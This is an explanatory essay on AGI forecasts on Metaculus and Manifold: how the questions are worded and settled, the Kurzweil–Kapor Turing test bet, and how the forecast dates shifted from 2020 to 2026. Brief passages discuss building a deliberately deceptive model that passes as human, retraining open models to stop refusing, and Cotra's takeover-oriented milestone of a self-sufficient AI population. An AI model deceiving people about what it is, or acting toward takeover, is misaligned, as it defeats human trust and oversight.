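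Many long-range markets also have few traders. Manifold listed only 23 on its copy of the general AI question in April 2026, against 1,900 forecasters for the original. The Metaculus user Anthony (2016) asked whether a machine will match graduate students in a two-hour exam before 2040. Expert interviewers would ask questions in text, images or speech, chosen to favour the humans. In late 2025, about 2,700 forecasters put the chance at 96%. A version with an earlier deadline, Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, had 32 traders. It stood at 74% in both April 2025 and May 2026, although AI had improved a great deal in between, so its price is better read as an old opinion than as a current forecast.

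Thin trading distorts a market more when its probability is divided among many years. In the early days of *AGI When?*, Manifold's market on a high-quality Turing test, traders complained that one person could shift the average by betting on a single late year. One trader noticed that 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044, which makes no sense as a forecast. Manifold did not yet allow limit orders on this market, so traders couldn't leave standing offers that would correct such prices.

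### Why Manifold's 2046 is not a usable forecast

In Manifold's high-quality Turing test market, *AGI When?*, traders forecast the year in which a system capable of passing exists, whether or not anyone has tested it. In May 2026 the market's page displayed "2,046 expected". Taken literally, this would put the traders' date sixteen years later than the forecasters' date on the general AI question, even though that question requires three other feats besides passing a Turing test.

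The literal reading can't be right unless traders think this test is far harder than the one in the bet. The latest available answer is 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later". Let *q* be the chance of success by the end of 2029. The mean is largest when all of *q* falls in 2029 and everything else in 2049, which gives 2029*q* + 2049(1 − *q*), or 2049 − 20*q*. For the mean to reach 2046, *q* can be at most 15%. At about the same time, traders gave the bet's test a 54% chance of being passed by the end of 2029, and *AGI When?* offers that test as one of two models for its own.

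The most likely cause is the way the site calculates the number. One trader on *AGI When?* explained that it multiplies each year by its price and adds up the results. If the prices don't total exactly 100% and the site doesn't correct for that, even a small discrepancy can shift the result by years, because the years are numbers above 2,000. With prices that total 100.7%, a true mean of 2032 would appear as 2046. This kind of error could also explain why two copies of the page saved on the same day in March 2026 showed 2038 and 2036.

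Even a correctly calculated mean would be later than the median here, because of the long tail of late years. In 2025, when the page displayed 2031, a trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. A forecast from this market therefore has to come from the prices for the individual years rather than the headline.

### The gap over the Kurzweil and Kapor bet

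In autumn 2025, the bet stood at 85% on Metaculus and 52% on Manifold's main market. Manifold's price has since risen to 54%. Unless the Metaculus forecast has changed since October 2025, the two platforms are still about 30 points apart, even though both forecasts cover the same test and deadline.

Differences in wording explain little of the difference in prices. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists a related market with the same title as Barnett's question, and that related market was priced at 55%, only three points above the main market. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* has a stricter rule. It pays out only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that Kurzweil has won. If traders were worried about technicalities, this market should have had the lowest price. In July 2025 it stood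 at 60%, though it had only 63 traders.

Traders might also doubt that anyone will give a capable machine the chance to pass, as several commenters on *AGI When?* argue. AI companies train their models to be honest about what they are, so a laboratory would have to build a deceptive model on purpose. One trader sold their shares for this reason. Another replied that the Long Now Foundation seems committed to holding a test in 2029.

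The two kinds of Manifold market allow a rough check on this explanation. *AGI When?* is officially about ability, and the bet is about an actual test. If traders thought machines would be able to pass but would never be tested, *AGI When?* should show a much higher probability than the bet. In 2025, when its page displayed a mean of 2031, *AGI When?* showed a 62% chance of success by the end of 2029. The bet stood at 58% in April 2025, when *AGI When?* displayed the same mean. The four-point difference leaves most of the gap unexplained, although some traders evidently priced the ability market as if it also required a test.

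Traders could be leaving the price uncorrected because a bet locks up their stake for years. In June 2026, a trader who believed the 85% figure could buy "yes" at 54% and expect to multiply the stake by 1.57 over three and a half years, or about 14% a year. Someone who can earn more mana than that on markets that settle next week has little reason to buy. But the wait also discourages bets on "no". If every trader believed 85% and wanted a return of 14% a year, the price could settle anywhere between 54% and 90%, so the wait doesn't explain why it is at the very bottom of that range.

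A side bet on Manifold suggests that some traders did think the price was too low. In autumn 2025, a market on whether the main bet market's price would rise above 80% by the end of 2026 put the chance at 56%. Those cases alone would justify a current price of 0.56 × 80%, or 45%. The actual price was 52%, which leaves only seven points for the other 44% of cases, so the bet would have to be worth 16% on average in those cases. Traders would have had to expect the price to either soar or collapse within little more than a year. More plausibly, one of the two markets was wrong, and the side market may well have been the thinner one.

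The way Metaculus combines forecasts may explain some of the difference. Its weighted median ignores how far below it the sceptics are, whereas sceptics with plenty of mana can pull a market price down. The number has also changed little, from about 88% when Manifold opened *AGI When?* to 85% in October 2025. But without the individual forecasts and their dates, we can't tell whether forecasters still hold that view or have just stopped updating.

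The best evidence against the 85% comes from Metaculus itself. If the probability is spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile, the October 2025 forecast on question 11861 implies about a 54% chance of a pass before 2030, almost exactly what Manifold's traders gave the bet. Question 11861 requires expert judges and foils, and no organisation has promised to run that test, but the bet has a stricter pass rule because the machine has to fool two of the three judges. For both Metaculus figures to be right, a machine would have to win the bet in at least two-thirds of the cases where nobody reports a pass on the expert version before 2030, which seems unlikely given how the tests differ.

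The 54% on Manifold has a different weakness, its age. In June 2026 the median for the general AI question on Metaculus was still February 2033, nearly three years later than it is now. The current median implies a little under a 50% chance that a system will be able to pass a two-hour multimodal test and do everything else on the list before 2030. If that is about right, a 54% chance for a typed test alone leaves very little chance that machines will by then be able to talk like a person but not assemble the car. The comparison is inexact, since the general AI question could settle on a developer's statement without anyone running the test. Even so, a probability of around two-thirds for the bet would fit the other forecasts better than either 54% or 85%.

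## How the rules for settling a question affect its date

The general AI question settles only when one system can do everything on its list and the public knows about it. Its date therefore depends on when a system meets the last requirement, and on any delay before somebody demonstrates or announces the result.

The rules remove part of that delay, because the recorded date goes back to the first public description of the system and its capabilities. If a system is first described in 2031 and passes the Turing test in 2033, the recorded date can still be 2031. But the developer may have withdrawn the system before the test, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 between the two San Diego experiments. If a successor passes instead, the recorded date is when the successor was first described, unless the question's author and the two AI experts vote that the older system also qualified.

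### Three requirements at 50% each

A question might set three requirements, each with a 50% chance of being achievable by the end of 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all three will be achievable by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If all three would become achievable together, because the same advance in AI would deliver them, the chance is 50%.

How much requiring all three delays the median depends on how quickly the chance of meeting each requirement grows. Suppose that no system meets any of them at the end of 2026, and that each has a 16% chance of being met in any year that begins with it unmet. The median date for each is then the end of 2030. If the three are independent, the chance that all have been met reaches 50% only when the chance for each reaches about 79%, the cube root of one half, in early 2036.

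| How the three requirements are related | Chance of all three by the end of 2030 | Median date for all three |
|---|---|---|
| They rise and fall together | 50% | End of 2030 |
| Equal chance that they are tied together or independent | 31% | August 2033 |
| They are independent | 12.5% | February 2036 |

A forecaster who judges the requirements one at a time could be right that each is likely to be met around 2030, yet be five years too early in predicting when all of them will be met.

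Metaculus's forecasts had a gap of this kind in late October 2025. The median for question 11861, the long test with expert judges, was 10 May 2029. For the general AI question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was June 2033 and the lower quartile was October 2028. If the probability is spread evenly between those two dates, forecasters gave the full list about a 28% chance of being met by May 2029, compared with 50% for the Turing test. The comparison is rough because the two questions had different forecasters and describe different tests. Still, forecasters evidently expected something other than conversation to delay the general AI question.

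### The general AI question, criterion by criterion

This is how the criteria for both questions stand in late 2026.

| Question | Criterion | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | MMLU | Almost certainly within reach | Nothing much, under the newer wording |
| General AI | APPS | Probably within reach | A published score, and perhaps a cleaner set of problems |
| General AI | Model car | Not shown | Any assembly of comparable length |
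| General AI | Two-hour test | Unknown | A test |
| General AI | One unified system | Not shown | A system that can both converse and build |
| Weakly general AI | Winograd schemas | Reportedly met | – |
| Weakly general AI | SAT mathematics | Met, unless a limit on training data applies | Knowledge of what the models trained on |
| Weakly general AI | Montezuma's Revenge | Not shown | A general system that finds all 24 rooms in time |
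| Weakly general AI | Loebner silver test | Depends on the reading | A test with informed judges |

The two written tests are the smallest obstacle. *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 blog review of the question, listed OpenAI's GPT-4o at 88.7% on MMLU, just short of the required 90%. Models have improved so much since then that a current one would almost certainly pass. The older wording is riskier because it requires at least 75% in every subject, so badly written questions in a single subject could cause a system that knows the material to fail.

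The only APPS score found for the same review was an old one, 22% for GPT-4. The review's guess that OpenAI's later o3 model would exceed 50% was based on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, where o3 scored 71.7% and GPT-4 scored 22.4%. Developers rarely test their best models on APPS any more, so a system may have met this criterion without anyone measuring it. The review also mentions possible errors in the problems. If 8% had faulty test cases, a system would have to solve 98% of the others to reach 90%. If more than 10% were faulty, no system could pass.

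The model car is probably the furthest off. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (March 2026) describes a robot that fitted nuts on both sides of a part at once during a three-hour trial in a car factory. It kept to the factory's pace of 76 seconds per task, but it repeated a single step. *FurnitureVLA*, a study of two-armed robots assembling full-size furniture, describes jobs of up to seven subtasks as "extreme long-horizon assembly".

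A detailed model car needs far more steps than that. Suppose a kit takes 100 steps and the robot can't correct its mistakes. At 90.2% success per step, it would finish about one kit in 30,000. To finish half, it would need 99.3% per step. But the rules require only one successful demonstration, so a laboratory willing to ruin 49 kits to complete one would need only about 96% per step, and less if the robot could notice a loose part and refit it.

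The Turing test is the other serious obstacle. Systems newer than those in the published experiments may well be good enough to pass, but nobody has reported a two-hour attempt. A forecaster therefore has to guess both when a machine could pass and when somebody will run the test that shows it.

The rule that all the abilities must belong to one system is also hard to apply. Xiaomi's robot uses one model for vision, language and action and another to refine its grip by touch, and *FurnitureVLA* adapts its model specifically for assembly. The administrators would have to decide whether a chatbot that sent instructions to such a robot satisfied the rule. It might, because it could report on its progress and name the parts, but it might also look like the bundle of specialist programs that the rule excludes.

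A developer's statement could settle the general AI question on Metaculus without any demonstration, but the rules require a "confident credible statement" that an existing system satisfies the criteria. In September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Metaculus question was still open two months later, with a median in 2030. Brockman's statement about AGI did not address the question's criteria, which include a task involving a model car.

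### The weakly general AI question

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports his list: GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only Montezuma's Revenge. It hardly matters that these were three different systems, since newer models can generally do what older ones could. But two of the three criteria count as met only under a lenient reading of the rules.

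Some copies of the question's text add to the SAT criterion that the system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Laboratories seldom publish what their models trained on, and the training data of a model trained on much of the web very probably includes more than ten. Under that wording, a laboratory might have to train a new model just to meet a criterion that AI, in any ordinary sense, met years ago.

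The other is the Turing test. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so somebody has to decide what would have won its silver medal. Metaculus's administrators noticed that judges in past contests had asked Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the medal implied "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an online essay, describes the finals up to 2018. Four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning one machine and one human, and a machine that fooled half of them would have won silver. Under this reading, GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games with students and online volunteers doesn't count. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could give dates years apart if only one of them accepts that result.

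The essay points out that even a perfect machine would sometimes lose by chance. If all four judges were guessing, the machine would fool at least two of them only 69% of the time. The criterion uses the word "reliably", but no contest with four judges can establish reliability. A small Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

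The Montezuma's Revenge requirement leaves less room for argument because its limit is a number: 100 hours of play, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. *TopoExplore* (2026) compared two programs designed to explore such games. The established one, Go-Explore, reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of its runs, and the new one in 60%. The successful runs took a median of 42 and 43 million frames respectively, or nearly 200 hours, about twice the limit. A faster version of either program still wouldn't settle the question, because it couldn't take the SAT or chat with a judge.

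General AI models were much worse at this game to begin with. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gave GPT-4o the screen and a list of possible actions. The model correctly identified fetching the key as its goal but couldn't carry out the moves, and it scored zero. GPT-4o was already old by then, and newer models are far better at learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of games that members of the public had also played. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

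Montezuma's Revenge also requires precisely timed jumps, but the rule allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests an experimenter could pause the game while the model thinks. A current model might therefore succeed. The model has probably read descriptions of all 24 rooms, so the administrators would have to decide whether following a remembered map counts as learning the game.

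### Whether anyone will build a machine that passes

The trader on *AGI When?* who sold shares because laboratories won't build a deceptive model expected this to delay any answer "by years", until a less scrupulous group produced a model without the usual restraints. Ordinary chatbots can also be identified by how they respond to requests they are trained to avoid. A model asked for a chemical weapon recipe is likely to decline with a short lecture. A judge could also ask both parties for something harmless that companies discourage in their models, such as a crude insult, and see which one hesitates.

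The experiments weaken this objection but don't refute it. Ordinary commercial models needed only a written persona to pose convincingly as people. Anyone can also download Meta's LLaMa, which did nearly as well as GPT-5 in the fifteen-minute games, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A university group could therefore run a typed test without any laboratory's consent. Outsiders would find it harder to make a model that also talks, looks at pictures and controls a robot, so the delay could be longer for the general AI question than for a test of conversation alone.

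The objection is a reason to expect somebody to demonstrate the ability later, not to expect the ability itself to arrive later. Forecasters should therefore add some delay on questions that require a demonstration, but not on *AGI When?*, which requires only that a capable system exist.

A machine may also fail because it knows too much. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot Mitsuku, gives the example of a judge asking for the population of Norway, where "no idea" would sound more human than the exact figure. According to the essay on the Loebner Prize, developers could fix this fairly easily with instructions or a little extra training. The personas in the recent experiments forget details and admit ignorance, which supports this claim for short games.

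Pretending to be human is harder over two hours, because the machine has to remember what it has claimed not to know and make the kinds of mistakes people make. A judge could give both parties a hard puzzle and watch how they get stuck. Still, a system that can solve the puzzle and has a good model of human error should be able to fake a struggle, so this seems to be an added difficulty rather than a lasting barrier.

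### Whether forecasters answer the written question

Critics of the Metaculus questions suspect that many users forecast their own idea of AGI and pay little attention to the criteria. The list of "key factors" on the general AI question supports this suspicion. In late 2026 the factors on Metaculus's page included funding for AI companies, regulation, computing power, the reliability of AI agents and a war between China and Taiwan. None concerned robot hands, model cars or Turing tests. In March 2026 the war had 84 votes, the most of any factor Longterm Wiki copied. The list is weak evidence about the forecasts, though, since many users don't vote on the factors and some labels make little sense, such as one indicating that a collapse in funding would hasten general AI.

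Some forecasters do seem to read the rules. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether it will be absurd to call the system that settles the general AI question AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that it will be. That figure means little with only seven traders, but the market does show people distinguishing between the label "AGI" and the question's list of requirements.

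If forecasters do answer the wrong question, their dates could be too early or too late. Someone who thinks of AGI as a machine that can do any intellectual work will ignore the model car and may give too early a date. Someone who imagines a machine that can run a company for a year is applying a harder standard than anything on the list, and may give too late a date. In a large crowd, these errors may partly cancel.

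### Seeming human and being powerful

In a Turing test, a machine gets no credit for being better than the person it competes against, and has to hide it. So AI systems could prove major mathematical results in 2026 while the general AI question stayed open. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, she had decided she was wrong, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), although on a closer look the case was less clear.

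None of this counts towards the general AI question, which doesn't require any new ideas. The ordinary people a machine is compared with in the Turing part couldn't prove a new theorem either. A machine no cleverer than a sociable student could pass that part, even if one that had transformed mathematics failed it because it sounded like a machine.

A machine that passes the test must have a good deal of common sense, memory and reasoning, because a determined judge has two hours to look for gaps in them. One trader on *AGI When?* defended the test on these grounds, arguing that Turing deliberately biased it against the machine so that a pass would leave no doubt. Failure is much weaker evidence, because a very capable system might fail because of its style. The test also doesn't show whether a machine can do things that take longer than an afternoon, such as learning a job or completing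 a project that lasts months.

Some researchers want to stop measuring AI against people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises an article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues. They propose asking whether a system's abilities suit its role, whether people who work with it gain or lose skills, and whether its use benefits society as a whole. These are sensible questions for a regulator, but they don't define a point at which a system passes, so they are hard to turn into a forecast of a date.

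In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone. She meant AI systems, together with the chips, power stations and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. She thought this might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She chose this milestone because she wants to know whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

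Her milestone requires robots that can maintain power stations and build chip factories, but it doesn't require an AI that can pass for human. For someone with her concerns, the model Ferrari task may therefore be a more informative part of the general AI question than the Turing test.

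## How the platform forecasts have moved since 2020

Metaculus's median forecast for the general AI question was in the 2050s at the start of 2022 and is now April 2030. Most of the drop happened within about fifteen months, and since then the median has risen by three years and come back down.

The early figures come mainly from news articles, blog posts and forum comments. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from spring 2023, gives 2050 as the weakly general AI forecast in early 2020, when about 20 people had taken part. Commenters in a forum discussion, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), recalled a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 in October 2021. They wrote only of "AGI", but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) describes much the same path for the weakly general AI question. The blog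 post New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) records forecast dates that match that question through the rest of 2022.

Fewer past forecasts are available for the general AI question. The Decoder reports that the forecast was mid-2057 about a year before its article was published. In a comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), Gabe M fitted a straight line to the question's median from the start of 2022. The line fell by 16 years per year and would have met the current date on Halloween 2023. It gives a forecast of about 2053 at the start of 2022 and 2040 at the end of October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an essay about a forecasting tournament, also quotes 2040.

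From 2025 onwards, the figures come from saved copies of Metaculus's pages. "Years left" is the time from the forecast to its median.

| Date of forecast | General AI: median | Years left | Weakly general AI: median | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | – | – | 2050 | 30 |
| August 2020 | – | – | 2032 | 12 |
| October 2021 | – | – | 2047 | 26 |
| Early 2022 | 2053 to 2057 | 31 to 35 | October 2042 | 20 to 21 |
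| 19 April 2022 | – | – | November 2032 | 10.6 |
| 19 June 2022 | – | – | 9 January 2029 | 6.6 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 18 | 2028 | 6 |
| 9 December 2022 | – | – | 30 October 2027 | 4.9 |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | 8.5 | January 2026 | 2.8 |
| January and February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | 11 December 2026 | 1.9 |
| July 2025 | – | – | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 |
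| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | – | – |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2026 | 8 November 2030 | about 4.2 | 3 September 2027 | about 1 |
| November or early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 | – | – |

The "summer 2026" row comes from the undated Metaculus listing, which was archived on 26 October but is probably older. The general AI question had 654 comments on 20 June, 670 in the listing and 686 in early December, so if comments arrived at a steady pace, the listing dates from about mid-September. Its lower quartile for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, suggests an earlier date, because forecasters usually keep that quartile several months after the current date. In August 2025, for example, it was more than four months away on Anthony's page for the question. The best guess is that the listing dates from between July and mid-September.

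### Why years left show more than the date

In February 2025 the Metaculus median for general AI was 4 April 2030, eleven days earlier than it is now. Because the date has barely moved in nearly two years, the forecast event is now 3.4 years away instead of 5.1, which leaves less time to prepare for it.

Forecasters have become years more optimistic since February 2025, even though the median date has not changed. The lower quartile that month was 10 October 2026, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that have now passed. Removing that quarter would by itself have moved the median to about the middle of 2034 if the probability was spread evenly between quartiles, or to a somewhat earlier date if it peaked early.

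The forecast for the weakly general AI question did the reverse. On Anthony's page, its median was 1.9 years away in January 2025 and 1.8 years away that July. In June 2026 it was 2.0 years away, so the date had moved back by eighteen months in about seventeen months. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because an event with the same chance of happening every year always has a median the same distance ahead. A distance of two years corresponds to a chance of about 29% a year. But it does mean forecasters thought the event was no closer after a year and a half of new models.

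### April 2022

In April 2022, the forecast for the weakly general AI question moved from 2042 to 2036 by the 12th and to 2033 by the 18th. According to Astral Codex Ten, the change coincided with news of the picture generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a model whose paper suggested that developers could get better results from the same computing power by training AI differently.

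The timing fits, but the size of the fall is hard to justify. Astral Codex Ten doubted that any of the three was a bigger advance than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E. It counted four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade and thought it odd that these three should halve the time remaining. It offered another explanation, that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read the website LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had just published a despairing post. Yudkowsky's post contained little new about dates, but it alarmed people.

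New forecasters may also have moved the median. One commenter in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* noticed that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, an increase of roughly 20%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest 60 out of 350 carry about four-fifths of the total. If most of those came from newcomers, the median could have fallen sharply without any earlier forecaster changing their mind. The forecast also moved quickly on 19 April, when New Savanna recorded a shift from November to June 2032 in under three hours.

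A passing panic should have faded, though, and the shift in the forecast lasted. By 19 June the median was January 2029. The new models therefore probably did persuade people, but a lasting change in who was forecasting could have moved the median in the same way.

The median forecast on the general AI question may have started falling before any of the three pieces of news. Gwern, a writer on AI who commented on Gabe M's graph, saw the median drift upwards throughout 2021 and then turn sharply downwards, apparently in December. Another commenter thought the data too noisy to identify a month, but mentioned that people had begun around then to discuss chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a language model's answers by having it write out its reasoning.

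### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Most of the drop in these forecasts came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though people often credit ChatGPT with it. By the end of October, the general AI median had already fallen from the 2050s to 2040, and the weakly general one from the 2040s to 2028. New Savanna checked the weakly general median on 9 December to see whether ChatGPT had made a difference, found it at October 2027, and concluded that any effect was small.

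The next large fall in the general AI median came a little later. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* gives the median as 2038, eleven years after weakly general AI, a gap that fits the figures for December 2022. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Chris_Leong reported that it was about ten years away, or around 2033. About five years of the fall therefore seem to have come during the winter between the two releases and the first days after GPT-4 came out.

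One commenter on that post explained why forecasters might react to a product whose abilities some insiders had known about for years. Before the public could use these models, the excitement about them sounded much like that about IBM's Watson, which had disappointed people, and people could only tell the difference by trying GPT-4. This is a sensible reason for a late update, but it also suggests that forecasters had given too little weight to insiders' reports.

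### The rise in 2025

Between spring 2023 and February 2025, the median forecast for general AI moved only from October 2031 to April 2030, but the time remaining until the forecast date fell from 8.5 years to 5.1. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that forecasts that general AI would arrive soon spread through the AI world after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the second half of 2025, forecasts moved to later dates than before those models were released. According to 80,000 Hours, AI became a little more useful every month throughout these changes.

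Metaculus forecasts moved in the same way. By 30 October 2025, the median forecast for general AI on Anthony's page was June 2033, more than three years later than the median in February.

The passage of time can account for up to 20 months of that 38-month rise. In February, forecasters had put a quarter of the probability before October 2026, and by the end of October 2025 about a tenth of the total was on dates that had already passed. Removing that tenth moves the median to around December 2031, again assuming an even spread. The other 18 months could reflect disappointment with AI or the arrival of about 300 new forecasters.

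### The fall in 2026

By early 2026 many specialists had changed their minds again. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. In April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward by about a year and a half in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group cited the length of software tasks that new models could complete and the rapid growth in sales of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

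Metaculus forecasters hardly reacted at first. Their median date for general AI was September 2032 in Longterm Wiki's copy from March and February 2033 in June. Then, within about three months, it moved earlier, to November 2030.

The cause of that drop is unclear. The evidence specialists were citing had been public since the winter, so either Metaculus forecasters were slow to respond to it or something new persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate, but it came out in September, possibly after the drop.

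On 10 November the AI Futures Project published a forecast with much shorter timelines, which people on Metaculus have since listed as a factor that "hastens" general AI. The median fell by 34 months between June and December, and it had already fallen by 27 when the forecast came out. The forecast can account for at most about seven months of the drop, plus whatever was needed to offset the passage of time.

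### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks that don't require a body.

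In August, three of them gave median dates for an easier milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists their medians as November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Two of the three now expect the harder milestone before the date they gave for the easier one.

Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

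They then projected the date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending what employees say about their own productivity gives the middle of 2028. The runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 had a median of February 2027. Most of these methods draw on estimates from or about a single company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

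The forecast bears only indirectly on the general AI question. A superhuman researcher wouldn't need to sound human or assemble a model car, though it might help somebody build a machine that could. That may be why the Metaculus median remains in 2030. Some forecasters may also disagree with the group. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below half in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He also complains that people were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

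### Whether a good forecast can drift

Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Metaculus in a Facebook post, where he described watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Forecasters who know they will give an earlier date next year should give it now. He wondered whether a prediction of what Metaculus would forecast in three years would be saner than its current forecast.

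The rule behind this is that a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that this rule restricts only the average. Someone at 80% may expect a nine in ten chance of being at 82% next week and a one in ten chance of being at 62%. The average is still 80%, but the forecast will usually rise. A run of small steps in one direction therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is irrational. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) accepted this correction when Lewis first posted the argument, and linked to an analysis suggesting that Metaculus is probably not slow to update.

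For a question about a date, the rule applies to the mean and to the chance of the event by any fixed day, but not to the median, which Metaculus displays. A median moves later as time passes without the event, so a sensible forecast might rise slowly for long periods and fall sharply when important news arrives. The general AI median has often followed this pattern, with slow rises in 2021 and 2025 and steep falls in 2022, early 2023 and the summer of 2026. The pattern is consistent with sensible forecasting, but the total fall of more than twenty years is harder to excuse. Either AI progress was that surprising, or the early forecasts were much too late.

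The direction of the forecasts was also less predictable than it now seems. Anyone who followed Yudkowsky's advice in April 2022 and moved their dates earlier looked right within a year. Anyone who did the same in February 2025 would have seen the crowd's forecast move later for the next eight months. Two trend lines also implied dates for general AI that have since passed. Gabe M's implied 31 October 2023, and another, fitted to the question's whole history, implied October 2025.

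If a crowd moves towards someone's view, that doesn't prove they are the better forecaster. Lewis imagines ten events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90%, while one person gives 99%. Nine happen, and on each of those the crowd drifts towards the bolder forecaster. But the penalty for the tenth is so large that the bolder forecaster scores worse overall, with 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180 on a common measure of error.

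### Movement compared with uncertainty removed

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) propose a test of rational updating that doesn't require judging what the news should have meant. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, they measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. A rational forecaster's movement must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. Too much movement suggests overreaction, and too little suggests updating too slowly.

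They illustrate this with the chance that two coin tosses will both be heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average of the two cases is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

Applying the test to Metaculus requires turning its forecast dates into a yes-or-no question, such as whether general AI will arrive by 15 April 2030. Its quartiles, including those from the June 2026 copy, give rough probabilities, assuming the chance is spread evenly between them.

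| Forecast made | Chance of general AI by 15 April 2030 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 50% | – |
| October 2025 | 33% | 0.029 |
| June 2026 | 32% | 0.000 |
| Summer 2026 | 45% | 0.017 |
| November or early December 2026 | 50% | 0.003 |

The probability fell and came back, so its movement was about 0.05, with no reduction in uncertainty. This is a very faint sign of overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a single question starting at 50%, movement must exceed 2.69 before one can reject rationality with 95% confidence, though their simulations suggest that the true cutoff may be about 1.3. The 0.05 figure also excludes all movement between the five readings.

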